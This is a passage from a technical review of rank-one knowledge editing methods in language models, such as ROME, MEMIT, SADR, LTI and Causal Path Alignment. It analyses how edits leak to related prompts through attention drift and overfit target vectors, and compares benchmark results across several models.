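For ROME, the update formula shows how. Write u for C⁻¹k\* divided by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, so that uᵀk\* = 1. The first edit, with target vector v₁, gives

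W₁ = W + (v₁ − Wk\*)uᵀ

The second edit starts from W₁, which returns v₁ for the subject key:

W₂ = W₁ + (v₂ − v₁)uᵀ = W + (v₂ − Wk\*)uᵀ

If the two keys are exactly the same, the first target vector cancels out, and the final matrix is the one that a single edit with v₂ would have produced. Any trace of the first fact must then come from v₂. The search for v₂ runs on a model that already contains the first edit, so v₂ may retain some of that fact, but the search objective does not require it to.

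Inserting both facts at once doesn't avoid the conflict. When their keys are identical, MEMIT has to fit one output to both target vectors, and the closest fit is near their average. Dong and colleagues found this problem with their batches of facts about John Smith.

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, studied the problem with edits made one after another and in batches. CounterFact had too few edits per subject to be much use, with 21,919 records for 20,391 subjects, or about 1.1 each. They therefore built a benchmark, S²RKE, from YAGO, a database that draws on Wikipedia and other sources. S²RKE has 22,064 edits for 4,503 subjects, with 3 to 13 edits each and an average of 4.9. People have the most, at 9.6 on average.

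One record is about the 2012 film *Double Xposure*. Its three edits move the film from China to Głogów County in Poland, change its date to 1910 and lengthen it from 6,300 to 7,200 seconds. These changes don't conflict, so a good editing method should be able to make all three.

In a pilot experiment, Duan and colleagues used MEMIT to edit GPT-J with records from CounterFact. They kept the total number of edits fixed but varied the number per subject from one to three. As the number per subject rose, fewer edits worked, both on the original prompts and on paraphrases. Scores on questions about other subjects hardly changed, and neither did perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text, so the usual checks for side effects would not have revealed the problem.

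The main experiment compared edits to the same subject with an equal number of edits to different subjects. It covered six methods and three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B), with 30 repetitions for each test. ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT) did markedly worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and KN (which alters individual neurons) were hardly affected. Duan and colleagues note that these three methods were also generally less effective. A method that often fails to insert a fact leaves fewer successful edits for later ones to disrupt, so these results don't establish that such methods handle repeated edits well.

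Another experiment tested whether later edits were the cause. The researchers made a series of edits in which the first and last were about either the same subject or different ones, then tested the first edit. It scored much lower when the last edit was about the same subject. They call this interference "related knowledge perturbation". It is a form of same-subject leakage in which the damaged fact was itself introduced by an edit.

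They trace the interference to the shared key. When they made pairs of MEMIT edits in GPT-J, the cosine similarity between the two keys was close to 1 for edits to the same subject, and the first edit failed much more often than when the subjects differed. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of the shared key from that of whatever else two facts about one subject have in common. A cleaner test would use different subjects with nearly identical keys. For ROME, though, the cancellation in the formula shows that a shared key is enough for the second edit to overwrite the first.

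Inserted facts may be more fragile than facts a model learned in training. Many layers can contribute to a learned fact, and a ROME edit replaces the output of only one of them. A fact inserted by ROME depends on that one output, which the next edit to the same subject replaces.

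## How attention carries the edit into the wrong answer

Attention carries the effect of a ROME edit from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. The edit changes the vectors that each attention head reads at "Louvre". Because attention weights depend on these vectors, the edit can also change how much weight the head gives to "Louvre". Wang and colleagues call this change in weights attention drift.

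For a single head, let a be the weight on "Louvre" and u the support for "Rome" that the head reads there per unit of weight. If the edit changes them to a′ and u′, the head's support for "Rome" changes by

a′u′ − au = a(u′ − u) + (a′ − a)u′

The term a(u′ − u) comes from the new content at the old attention weight, and the term (a′ − a)u′ comes from attention drift. Suppose the weight a is 0.1 and the edit raises u from 0.5 to 10. With no drift, support for "Rome" rises by 0.95. If the weight also grows to 0.3, drift adds another 2.

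An edit can therefore leak without any drift in attention weights. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examined how attention heads retrieve facts in Pythia-2.8b, an unedited open model. Some heads read the same kind of attribute from a name regardless of the question. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one head still adds support for "basketball". Other parts of the model support country names in general, and the model usually answers correctly because the right answer gets both kinds of support. If an edit makes the support for "Rome" that heads read from "Louvre" strong enough, the model could answer "Rome" even when asked about the Louvre's architect.

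### Tracing the wrong answer through GPT-J

To find where the damage travels, Wang and colleagues edited layer 5 of GPT-J with ROME, ran the edited model on test prompts, and stored the output of every MLP and attention layer at every token. They ran the unedited model on the same prompts, replacing a few of its outputs with the stored ones. If this makes the unedited model less likely to give the right answer, the copied outputs carry some of the damage.

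On prompts that mention the edited subject before asking about another one, copying six consecutive MLP layers at one token lowered the right answer's probability by up to 4.59 percentage points. Copying six attention layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points, and the complete edit lowered it by 5.26 points. As expected, the MLP layers with the largest effect were close to the edited layer. For attention, the effect came from the middle and upper layers at the last token of the prompt. Results were similar for questions about other properties of the edited subject.

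The two effects add up to more than the total because they are stages of the same process. The changed MLP output at the name alters what attention later carries, so each substitution accounts for much of the same damage. The total of 5.26 points also exceeds the 3.4-point drop in the main results, probably because the tracing used a different sample of prompts.

This experiment shows that the output of attention carries the wrong answer. But that output combines the attention weights with the content, so copying it can't show which of them changed.

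### How closely drift follows leakage

To measure drift, Wang and colleagues compared the last token's attention weights before and after the edit. They computed the KL divergence for each head and summed it over the layers where attention had mattered. They correlated this total, and several narrower measures, with the probability of the new object on each prompt.

| Measure | Correlation, mention prompts | Correlation, same-subject prompts |
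|---|---|---|
| Drift over all tokens and heads | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Largest change in one head's attention to the subject's last token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Largest change in one head's attention to other tokens | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Change in attention to the subject's last token, all heads added up | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Length of the hidden vector after the edit | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Distance the edit moved the hidden vector | 0.01 | 0.31 |

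They conclude that the main trigger is certain heads attending too much to the subject's last token. Results on the mention prompts support this, but by small margins. On same-subject prompts, however, total drift over all tokens correlates better with the wrong answer (0.62) than the single-head measure does (0.53).

Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about 38% of the variation in the new object's probability. Drift might also be a by-product of strong edits, which would leak more for other reasons. The last two rows are some evidence against this, because the size of the change barely predicts the leak on mention prompts. But two vectors of the same length can support "Rome" to very different degrees, so length is a poor measure of an edit's strength.

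### Putting the old attention weights back

A better test is to undo the drift and see whether the leak shrinks. Wang and colleagues recorded the unedited model's attention weights on each test prompt. They then ran the edited model on the same prompt with the recorded weights in ten consecutive layers, leaving the edited content in place. In the formula above, this removes (a′ − a)u′ in those layers and leaves a(u′ − u).

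Restoring weights in the middle and upper layers helped on both tests. The paper reports that the right answer's probability rose by 28.6% and 739.2%, and that the new object's fell by 54.0% and 89.6%, but doesn't state which figure belongs to which test. The average probabilities in the main results allow a check:

| If the increase of | applies to | the right answer rises from | to | Unedited model |
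|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.6% | mention prompts | 10.5% | 13.4% | 13.8% |
| 739.2% | mention prompts | 10.5% | 87.7% | 13.8% |
| 28.6% | same-subject prompts | 3.3% | 4.2% | 8.8% |
| 739.2% | same-subject prompts | 3.3% | 27.6% | 8.8% |

The smaller increase almost certainly belongs to the mention prompts, because otherwise the edited model would be far better than the unedited one. That leaves 739.2% for the same-subject prompts, and even there it would make the right answer three times as probable as it was before the edit. The researchers may have used another sample, or averaged the relative increases, which could let a few prompts that started near zero dominate the result. The 739.2% figure is best read only as a sign that the repair was large.

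With the same assignment, the new object's probability falls from 24.9% to about 11.5% on mention prompts and from 48.4% to about 5% on same-subject prompts. If the probability on mention prompts was about 3% before the edit, restoring the weights removed roughly 60% of the increase. The rest could come from edited content that attention still reads at the old weights, or from drift outside the ten layers.

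A narrower version of the experiment restored only the attention score between the last token of the prompt and the last token of the subject. This had nearly as large an effect as restoring all the weights. It is the best evidence that extra attention to the edited name causes much of the leakage, because the intervention changes little else.

### Restraining attention during the edit

Wang and colleagues turned this finding into a remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR). It keeps ROME's subject key and update formula, so the edit response at every token stays the same. The only difference is in the search for the target vector, which now minimises

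L(z) + γ · Σ KL( A ‖ A_z )

L(z) is ROME's original objective. A lists the attention weights that a head assigns from the prompt's last token in the unedited model, and A_z lists them with the candidate vector z in place. The sum runs over the restrained heads in all layers, and the method averages it over the random texts placed before the prompt. The constant γ, 0.01 for GPT-J, sets the strength of the penalty. The search computes all of this on the edited prompt, "The Louvre is in", and never uses a leakage prompt.

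In each layer, SADR finds the highest weight that any head of the unedited model gives to the subject's last token, and it penalises a head only when its weight with z in place exceeds that maximum. For example, suppose three heads in a layer originally give "Louvre" weights of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, so the limit is 0.4. If a candidate vector raises them to 0.35, 0.3 and 0.5, SADR penalises only the head at 0.5. It does not penalise the head that went from 0.05 to 0.35, although that head's weight on "Louvre" has increased sevenfold.

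Restraining every head worked less well in GPT-J, both for inserting the new fact and for protecting the others. Wang and colleagues infer that some drift is harmless. The table shows their main results for ROME on GPT-J, as percentages.

| Test | Unedited | ROME | ROME with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object beats old one, edited prompts | 20.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| New object beats old one, paraphrases | 17.7 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
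| Other subjects, edited one not mentioned | 82.4 | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| Other subjects, edited one mentioned first | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 |
| Other properties of the edited subject (Relation Score) | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 |

SADR more than doubles the Relation Score, but the model still fails 72% of the questions about the edited subject's other properties. SADR recovers 60% of the performance that ROME loses relative to the unedited model on the mention test, but only 23% on the Relation Score.

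The edit also weakens more than the scores reflect. On paraphrases, the new object is still more probable than the old one 96.4% of the time, but its average probability drops from 76.9% to 53.7%. On the edited prompts themselves, its average probability stays above 99%.

SADR used 80 search steps on GPT-J and plain ROME used 20, so the last two columns differ in more than the penalty. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps, the learning rate and the weight of the essence-drift penalty in plain ROME to check whether ordinary tuning could do as well. SADR gave a better balance between inserting the fact and avoiding leakage than any of these adjustments.

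The other models show the same imbalance between the two kinds of leakage. The table gives the scores for ROME with SADR and the share of ROME's loss that SADR recovers.

| Model | Mention test | Loss recovered | Relation Score | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 50.5 | 39% | 29.9 | 16% |
| GPT-J, 6B | 49.4 | 60% | 27.8 | 23% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 58.5 | 52% | 47.7 | 29% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 59.5 | 55% | 56.3 | 36% |
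| GPT-NeoX, 20B | 35.0 | 53% | 34.9 | 29% |

With MEMIT on GPT-NeoX, SADR hardly helped on the mention test, raising the score from 16.2% to 18.5% when the unedited model scored 58.3%.

One possible reason the repair is weaker on same-subject questions is that the edit has erased or obscured other facts about the subject, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Another is that the model has to attend to "Louvre" to answer a question about the Louvre, so the old weight a is already large and the new content gets through without drift. The patching experiment makes this second explanation less convincing, because restoring the old weights seems to have removed about 90% of the new object's probability on these prompts. SADR may leave more drift in place on these prompts, since it restrains attention only on the edited prompt and only above the limit.

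### One mask that reverses many edits

Wang's team treats excess attention as a fault that a better edit can avoid. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue that ROME and MEMIT edits work through this excess attention. On their account, an edit writes such a strong signal at the subject that later layers attend to it disproportionately, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

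Their main evidence is a mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same shape as the edited matrix. The mask sets the matrix's weights to zero wherever the grid has a zero. For each model, they trained one mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits to make the old object more probable than the new one again. The training also limited how many weights the mask could remove and kept the model's output close to the original.

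In GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10% of the edited matrix reversed 82% of 1,700 ROME edits it had not been trained on. Masks reversed 79% of such edits in Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and 68% in Qwen2.5 (7 billion), where the mask removed 15% of the matrix. Masks for MEMIT edits reversed between 70% and 78%. On ten relations absent from the training edits, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

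In GPT-2 XL, the masked model's most probable word matched the unedited model's for 77% of the new edits. This is good evidence that most edits leave the old fact retrievable. A mask trained on other people's native languages can't contain the information that Danielle Darrieux spoke French, so "French" must come from what remains of the model.

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) also found that old answers can return after ROME and MEMIT edits. Putting a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt could make an edited Llama 3 name Biden again. They traced this effect to particular attention heads in later layers. But these openings all mention the old answer, so the heads might be copying it from the prompt. The mask avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged.

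Holmov and colleagues then kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Their conclusion that the mechanism the mask removes is necessary for editing is too strong, since more than a third of the edits still worked. They also report no comparison with a random mask of the same size. ROME's formula makes the complete matrix return the target vector for the subject key, and a matrix with a tenth of its weights set to zero will generally return something else. Some edits may have failed for that reason, regardless of any effect on attention.

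Holmov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, the edit's changes at the masked positions are about a tenth as large as its changes to the matrix overall, so the mask doesn't mainly delete what the edit wrote. Much of its effect must come from removing original weights in a way that counteracts the edit. This doesn't weaken the evidence that the old facts survive, but it makes the mask a less direct guide to how an edit works.

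### A larger contribution is not more attention

A separate measurement links the mask to attention. Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens, which translates a layer's output into support for particular words, to compare MLP and attention layers before and after an edit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer's support for the new fact after a ROME edit was 4.55, about 35 times the 0.13 it gave the original fact in the unedited model. Attention layers further up also added much more support after the edit. In Llama 3.2, the increase at the edited layer was modest, and the jump in attention came later, in layers 19 to 21. Applying the mask removed most of these increases.

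They call the pattern "overattention", but they measured each layer's contribution to the output. For one head reading one token, that contribution is the attention weight a times the content u. A weight of 0.3 on content worth 5 contributes 1.5, and so does a weight of 0.6 on content worth 2.5. If the signal at the name becomes many times stronger, attention's contribution will grow even if no head attends to the name more than before. It will shrink again when a mask weakens the signal at its source, as the mask did in GPT-2 XL.

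Other work shows that an edit can change what a head passes on, which doesn't require attention drift. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) examines a ROME edit in GPT-2 whose new object is "Intel". Before the edit, one head in layer 15 attended to the token "controller" in the subject and passed on "controller". Afterwards, the same head passed on "Intel" because the edit had changed the information at that token. In another example, an edit changed the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China. When asked for the official currency of Mugler's home country, the edited model answered "China", and a head that had previously extracted the correct answer now extracted "China". These are single cases, and the study doesn't report how much the attention weights changed.

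*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) describes a related effect of many successive edits. Repeated AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B raised layer 8's share of the total length of the layers' output vectors from 1% to 7%. The paper calls this "importance hacking", because the edited layers come to outweigh the rest of the model. A single edit may not have the same effect.

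*The Anatomy of an Edit* suggests that attention contributes heavily to successful edits in general. Cao and colleagues measured how much each layer's output raised or lowered the log-probability of the old and new objects in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. With ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning, attention in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the increase in the new object's log-probability. The same was true when they put the new fact in the prompt of an unedited model, where no altered weights could have hijacked attention.

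Cao and colleagues found that MLP layers help attention suppress the old object, but Holmov's team found that the MLP layers above the edit behaved much as they had before it. The studies used different measures, so they could both be right, and neither measured attention weights.

Cao and colleagues also tested the role of attention with their steering method, MEGA. When they steered only the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, 98% of 120 CounterFact edits worked, compared with 3% when they steered only the MLP outputs in the same layers. Changing the attention outputs is evidently enough to change an answer, but because MEGA alters those outputs directly, the experiment doesn't show how attention produces them.

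### Whether an edit needs excess attention

SADR restrains attention and nearly every edit still works, while Holmov's mask, which is supposed to remove excess attention, stops most edits from working. These results conflict only if "attention" means the same thing in both papers. Every ROME edit needs attention to deliver the new object, so a large contribution from attention is expected. The dispute is over whether the last token must also give the name more weight than it did before the edit.

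SADR's 99.8% success rate is evidence against that claim but doesn't refute it, because a head can multiply its attention to the name and still stay under the limit, and the penalty discourages drift above the limit but doesn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues don't report how much drift remained on the edited prompts.

They came closer to an answer with 100 ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. During the search for the target vector, they blocked the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights. The search could then improve the vector only through the content that attention reads, and nothing in the gradient favored making the name attract more attention. The new object still reached a probability above 95% in about half of the edits, the "easy" group, but fell short in the rest, the "hard" group. Specificity here is the score on the mention test.

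| Group | Version of ROME | Edit works | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | unedited model | 18.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| | ordinary | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| | gradient blocked | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Hard | unedited model | 14.3 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
| | ordinary | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| | gradient blocked | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

About half the edits evidently don't depend on a search that exploits attention weights. Even in the hard group, the new object was more probable than the old one in 71% of cases, though often less probable than ordinary ROME would make it. The harder an edit was to make without exploiting attention weights, the more drift ordinary ROME produced for the same fact (correlation 0.75). So Holmov's account may be nearly right for some facts and wrong for others.

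The modified search also recovered about 60% of the specificity that ordinary ROME lost in each group, much as SADR did on GPT-J. But blocking a gradient doesn't keep the attention weights from changing. A vector optimized only for its content may still happen to attract extra attention, so these edits could involve some drift.

An older experiment suggests that changing attention alone is not enough. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the matrices that compute attention in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, leaving the MLP layers unchanged. The model learned to complete the edited prompt with the new object, but in their sample texts it didn't carry the fact over to paraphrases, whereas ROME did. This fits the formula for a single head, where drift helps "Rome" only if the head can read support for "Rome" at the name.

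A small extension of Wang's patching test would decide whether edits need excess attention. It would run a ROME-edited model on the edited prompt itself, "The Louvre is in", with every attention weight above the edited layer set to its value in the unedited model. If "Rome" kept nearly all of its probability, edits would not need the excess attention, and removing drift should weaken them little. If "Rome" lost that probability, the strong form of Holmov's claim would hold for edits as ROME now makes them. Wang's team restored attention weights only on the leakage prompts, and Holmov's team didn't restore them at all.

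The same run could use Chughtai and colleagues' method for splitting a head's contribution by the token it attends to. Applying it to the subject's last token before and after the edit would separate a(u′ − u) from (a′ − a)u′ for every head, on both edited prompts and leakage prompts. GPT-2 XL would be the natural starting model because both groups have edited it.

If the edit fails with the old attention weights, a different target vector might still work with them. ROME chose its vector while attention was free to change, so that vector may depend on the change. Repeating the search with the attention weights fixed at their old values, instead of only blocking their gradient, would show whether a vector exists that works without the change.

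## Whether a different target vector or edit site stops the leak

SADR keeps ROME's edit at the subject's name and recovers only part of what the edit damages. Other researchers have tried larger changes, based on two competing explanations of the leak. The first is that ROME edits the wrong token. Most of the question comes after the name, so an edit at the name can't depend on that part, and the proposed fix is to edit a later token. The second is that the search overfits the target vector to one sentence, so that the name alone is enough to produce the new object.

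If the choice of token causes the leak, every edit keyed to the subject's name should leak about as much as ROME. If the target vector causes it, a better vector at the same token should leak much less.

### Editing at the end of the relation

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu and colleagues moved the rank-one edit to the last token of the relation (the word "in" in "The Louvre is in"). The vector at that token can depend on both the subject and the relation. Their method, RETS, edits the 36th of 48 layers in GPT-2 XL and the 18th of 28 in GPT-J, both later than the layers ROME edits.

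They chose this site because they had found through causal tracing that the relation matters mostly at its last token. They translated the vector there into words at each layer and counted how many of the 50 top-ranked words appeared in a list of 200 plausible answers for the relation, taken from Wikidata. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the top words at layer 35 of GPT-2 XL included "English", "Arabic" and "Hindi". Switching off the MLP layers at this token reduced the share of plausible answers much more than switching off attention, which is why RETS edits an MLP.

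This evidence shows that the information passes through the last token, not that the fact is stored there. The information has to pass through that token because the model predicts the next word from it. The tracing effect was also only 0.06 percentage points in Llama 2, compared with 2.23 in GPT-2 XL.

An edit at this token needs something to tie it to the Louvre. RETS adds a subject constraint, which collects the keys at the last relation token for 20,000 CounterFact prompts and tells the update to preserve the outputs for those keys too. In the update formula, C becomes

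M = C + KKᵀ

where the columns of K are the extra keys. The subject key k\* gives way to the key at the end of "The Louvre is in". The table shows the original results, in per cent except for fluency.

| Model | Method | Paraphrases | Other subjects | Other properties of the subject | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 | 622.6 |
| | RETS, no constraint | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 | 626.1 |
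| | RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 | 577.4 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 | 620.5 |
| | RETS, no constraint | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 | 618.1 |
| | RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 | 542.4 |

Without the constraint, the edit preserves the Louvre's other properties but causes the model to place many other things in Rome. Adding the constraint removes most of these errors but makes the model's output less fluent.

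The leak changes direction because prompts with the same relation and different subjects have more similar keys than paraphrases do. Liu and colleagues measured average cosine similarities of 0.54 and 0.39, respectively. "The Eiffel Tower is in" therefore tends to produce a key closer to that of the edited Louvre prompt than a reworded question about the Louvre does. Plain cosines don't translate directly into edit responses, but these fit both the damage to other subjects and the weak results on paraphrases.

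The formula probably also explains the loss of fluency. For a given key, using C alone gives the smallest average squared edit response over ordinary text. Replacing C with M lowers the response at the protected keys but cannot lower that average, and may raise it. Liu and colleagues likewise say that the constraint disturbs what the matrix already stores.

Several of the same researchers later returned to editing at the subject's name. In *Unveiling and Eliminating the Shortcut Learning for Locate-Then-Edit Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a new search for the target vector. The 2026 version, *Causal Path Alignment*, also retests RETS. On GPT-J, RETS scored 81.5% on the subject's other properties, but it scored lower than ROME on other subjects (61.4% compared with 79.3%) and on fluency (531 compared with 621).

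In Qwen2.5 7B, RETS did worse than ROME on both kinds of question, scoring 52.9% against 70.7% on other properties and 42.7% against 82.2% on other subjects. A poor choice of layer could be responsible, since RETS was developed on other models. But even the better results rely on constraint prompts from the same benchmark as the test, so RETS might protect other subjects less well outside that benchmark.

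### Overfitting and the EVOKE benchmark

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, argue for the other diagnosis. In their example, an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. When asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the edited model answers "Steve Jobs", the edit's new object. On questions of this kind, ROME raised the new object's average probability in GPT-J from 0.27% to 41%.

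They call this editing overfit. The search sees one fact, in one wording, and the only thing it has to achieve is a high probability for the new object. Their benchmark, EVOKE, has 1,489 false facts from CounterFact and RippleEdits, with four tests in which the new object is the wrong answer. One edit moves the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia:

| EVOKE's name for the test | Example | Right answer |
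|---|---|---|
| Subject Specificity | "The profession of Spike Hughes is" | musician |
| Prefix Distraction | "Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from" | London |
| Relation Specificity | "Max Mosley originates from" | London |
| Multi-hop Reasoning | A question about a well-known food from Hughes's home city | cheesesteaks |

EVOKE's metric names are easy to confuse with those in CounterFact_RS. Subject Specificity measures same-subject leakage, as R-Specificity does in CounterFact_RS. Prefix Distraction measures mention leakage and follows the design of CounterFact+.

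EVOKE uses three main measures:

- Direct Probability (DP) is the average probability of the new object.
- Correct Answer Probability (CAP) is the average probability of the right answer.
- The Editing Overfit Score (EOS) is the share of prompts on which P\*(right answer) > P\*(new object).

Despite its name, a higher EOS is better. It follows the same rule as the Relation Score. The edit changes the correct answers to multi-hop questions, so these have two more measures. One is the probability of the old answer, and the other is how often the new correct answer is more probable than the old one.

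Zhang and colleagues first tried standard methods for reducing overfitting. Inserting many facts at once made little difference to leakage. Limiting the size of the weight change in fine-tuning reduced it only when the edits also failed on paraphrases as a result.

Another experiment changed the sentences used in MEMIT's search for the target vector. Adding five rewordings of the edited fact made the edited model do better on paraphrases but worse on all four leakage tests. Adding five facts about the same subject with other relations instead, such as "Microsoft is headquartered in Redmond", made it do better on all four. The edit stayed at the same token, so the improvement must come from the target vector. GPT-4o wrote the extra facts to resemble the same-subject test, which may inflate the gain on that test but doesn't explain the gain on mention prompts.

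### Imitating a model that has read the fact

Models leak less when the new fact is in the prompt than when ROME writes it into the weights, as RippleEdits showed. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), uses a prompted model as the example to follow. For the Spike Hughes edit, it works like this:

1. The unedited model reads "Imagine that Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia", followed by the edited prompt.
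2. LTI records the vector at the last token of the name in a higher layer (the 15th in GPT-J), along with the model's probabilities for the next word.
3. The search then looks for a target vector that makes the model reproduce both without the "Imagine that" sentence, and that also makes "Philadelphia" likely.

The search minimises

λ · KL(subject vectors) + β · KL(next-word probabilities) − α · log P("Philadelphia")

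where the constants λ, β and α set the weight of each part. ROME's subject key and update formula stay the same.

Much of LTI's improvement over plain ROME comes from the term that matches next-word probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, LTI performed about as well as ROME. When they instead removed the term for the subject vectors, LTI still did better than ROME, but not as well as the full method.

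One plausible reason is that this term discourages overshooting. ROME's main objective always improves when the new object becomes more probable. Raising that probability from 90% to 99% on the edited prompt multiplies the odds by 11. If the odds rose by the same factor on a question where the new object had a probability of 5%, that probability would rise to about 37%. Overshooting could therefore make the leak much larger while barely changing the result on the edited prompt.

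The table gives EOS in per cent and the share of ROME's loss that LTI recovers.

| Model | Test | Unedited | ROME | ROME with LTI | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | mention | 54.6 | 15.2 | 28.2 | 33% |
| | same subject | 85.6 | 21.8 | 30.8 | 14% |
| GPT-J | mention | 64.8 | 32.6 | 49.7 | 53% |
| | same subject | 80.4 | 6.8 | 28.4 | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | mention | 58.4 | 46.7 | 53.1 | 55% |
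| | same subject | 97.4 | 45.6 | 57.4 | 23% |

LTI, like SADR, recovers a larger share of the loss on mention prompts than on same-subject questions. In GPT-J the two methods recover similar shares, although they were tested on different benchmarks. With LTI, success on paraphrases fell by three to four points in each model. This drop is too small to explain LTI's gains, whereas weak edits may explain the gains of constrained fine-tuning.

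LTI depends on the unedited model using the new fact when the prompt states it. Zhang and colleagues note that LTI may work less well in models that tend to answer from their existing knowledge despite the prompt, or that learn poorly from their prompts.

### Causal Path Alignment

Liu and colleagues describe the problem as a shortcut in which the search learns to get the new object from the name and neglects the relation. They support this with two kinds of evidence.

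The first comes from gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each vector would affect the search objective. Over 100 ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the gradients were largest at the last token of the name and the last token of the relation. In Qwen2.5 7B, both peaks lasted through all 20 steps of the search. Liu and colleagues conclude that a route through the relation was available throughout. But the edit's effect at the name has to pass through the relation's last token to change the prediction, so a large gradient at that token is expected and doesn't establish a separate route.

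Causal tracing gives somewhat better evidence. They compared the effect of restoring MLP outputs before and after an edit. When the edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the largest effect at her name rose from about 0.2 to 0.8, while the effect at the relation words stayed flat or fell. Part of this rise is also unavoidable, because restoring the output at the name restores the edit itself. Edits made with their own method are the useful comparison, because they also work but show a smaller imbalance between the name and the relation words.

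That method, Causal Path Alignment (CPA), splits the search in two. It uses an anchor layer above the edited one, such as layer 11 for an edit at layer 6 of GPT-J.

1. CPA replaces the vector at the last token of "The Louvre is in", in the anchor layer, with a free vector h. It adjusts h until the model predicts "Rome", with a penalty on other changes to the prediction. The result is h\*.
2. CPA then puts a free vector z at "Louvre" in the edited layer and adjusts it until the model itself computes something close to h\* at the anchor. In simplified form, it minimises ‖F(z) − h\*‖, where F(z) is the vector that reaches the anchor.

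The final z becomes the target vector, and ROME's formula writes it into the matrix for the usual subject key.

Liu and colleagues derive the two steps from the joint probability of the new object and the anchor vector:

P("Rome", h | z) = P("Rome" | h, z) · P(h | z) ≈ P("Rome" | h) · P(h | z)

The approximation assumes that z has no further influence once h is known, which isn't strictly true because layers above the anchor can still attend to "Louvre". But the approximation may be part of why CPA works. The second step doesn't reward a signal that later layers read directly from the name, and it aims at a fixed vector instead of an ever higher probability for "Rome". Neither step uses questions about the Louvre's other properties, so CPA's success can't come from training on them.

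The next table compares the methods in the 2026 tests, in per cent. The last column is EVOKE's EOS.

| Model | Method | Edit works | Other subjects | Other properties, CounterFact_RS | Other properties, EVOKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 99.8 | 75.4 | 45.7 | 21.6 |
| | RETS | 100.0 | 67.9 | 78.7 | 61.4 |
| | LTI | 99.9 | 75.7 | 57.2 | 31.4 |
| | CPA | 98.7 | 76.5 | 72.2 | 36.5 |
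| GPT-J | ROME | 100.0 | 79.3 | 52.8 | 6.1 |
| | RETS | 100.0 | 61.4 | 81.5 | 30.7 |
| | LTI | 99.8 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 32.5 |
| | CPA | 99.6 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 99.8 | 82.2 | 70.7 | 42.6 |
| | RETS | 99.5 | 42.7 | 52.9 | 70.5 |
| | LTI | 99.5 | 83.7 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| | CPA | 96.2 | 84.0 | 92.2 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ROME | 100.0 | 61.3 | 56.9 | 45.3 |
| | RETS | 92.0 | 73.6 | 83.2 | 29.0 |
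| | LTI | 100.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 | 59.8 |
| | CPA | 99.5 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 62.8 |

CPA improves on ROME for both kinds of question in every model, and its fluency stays within about four points of ROME's. It beats LTI by only one point on GPT-J's CounterFact_RS score, but by more elsewhere. RETS preserves the subject's other properties best in GPT-2 XL, but it is worse at leaving other subjects unchanged.

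CPA also helps other editing methods. In Qwen2.5 7B, it raised the CounterFact_RS score from 64.7% to 90.6% with MEMIT and from 65.0% to 88.9% with AlphaEdit. Edit success fell from 100% to 93.8% with MEMIT and to 92.0% with AlphaEdit.

An ablation on GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5 14B shows why CPA needs both steps. With only the first step, the edit preserved the subject's other properties, but the score on other subjects dropped to between about 20% and 35%, the same failure as RETS without its constraint. The other variant optimised the vector at the name directly for the new object, as ROME does, and scored about 46% on the subject's other properties. This variant isn't exactly CPA's second step alone, because that step would have no target h\* without the first.

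### Weaker edits and lost answers

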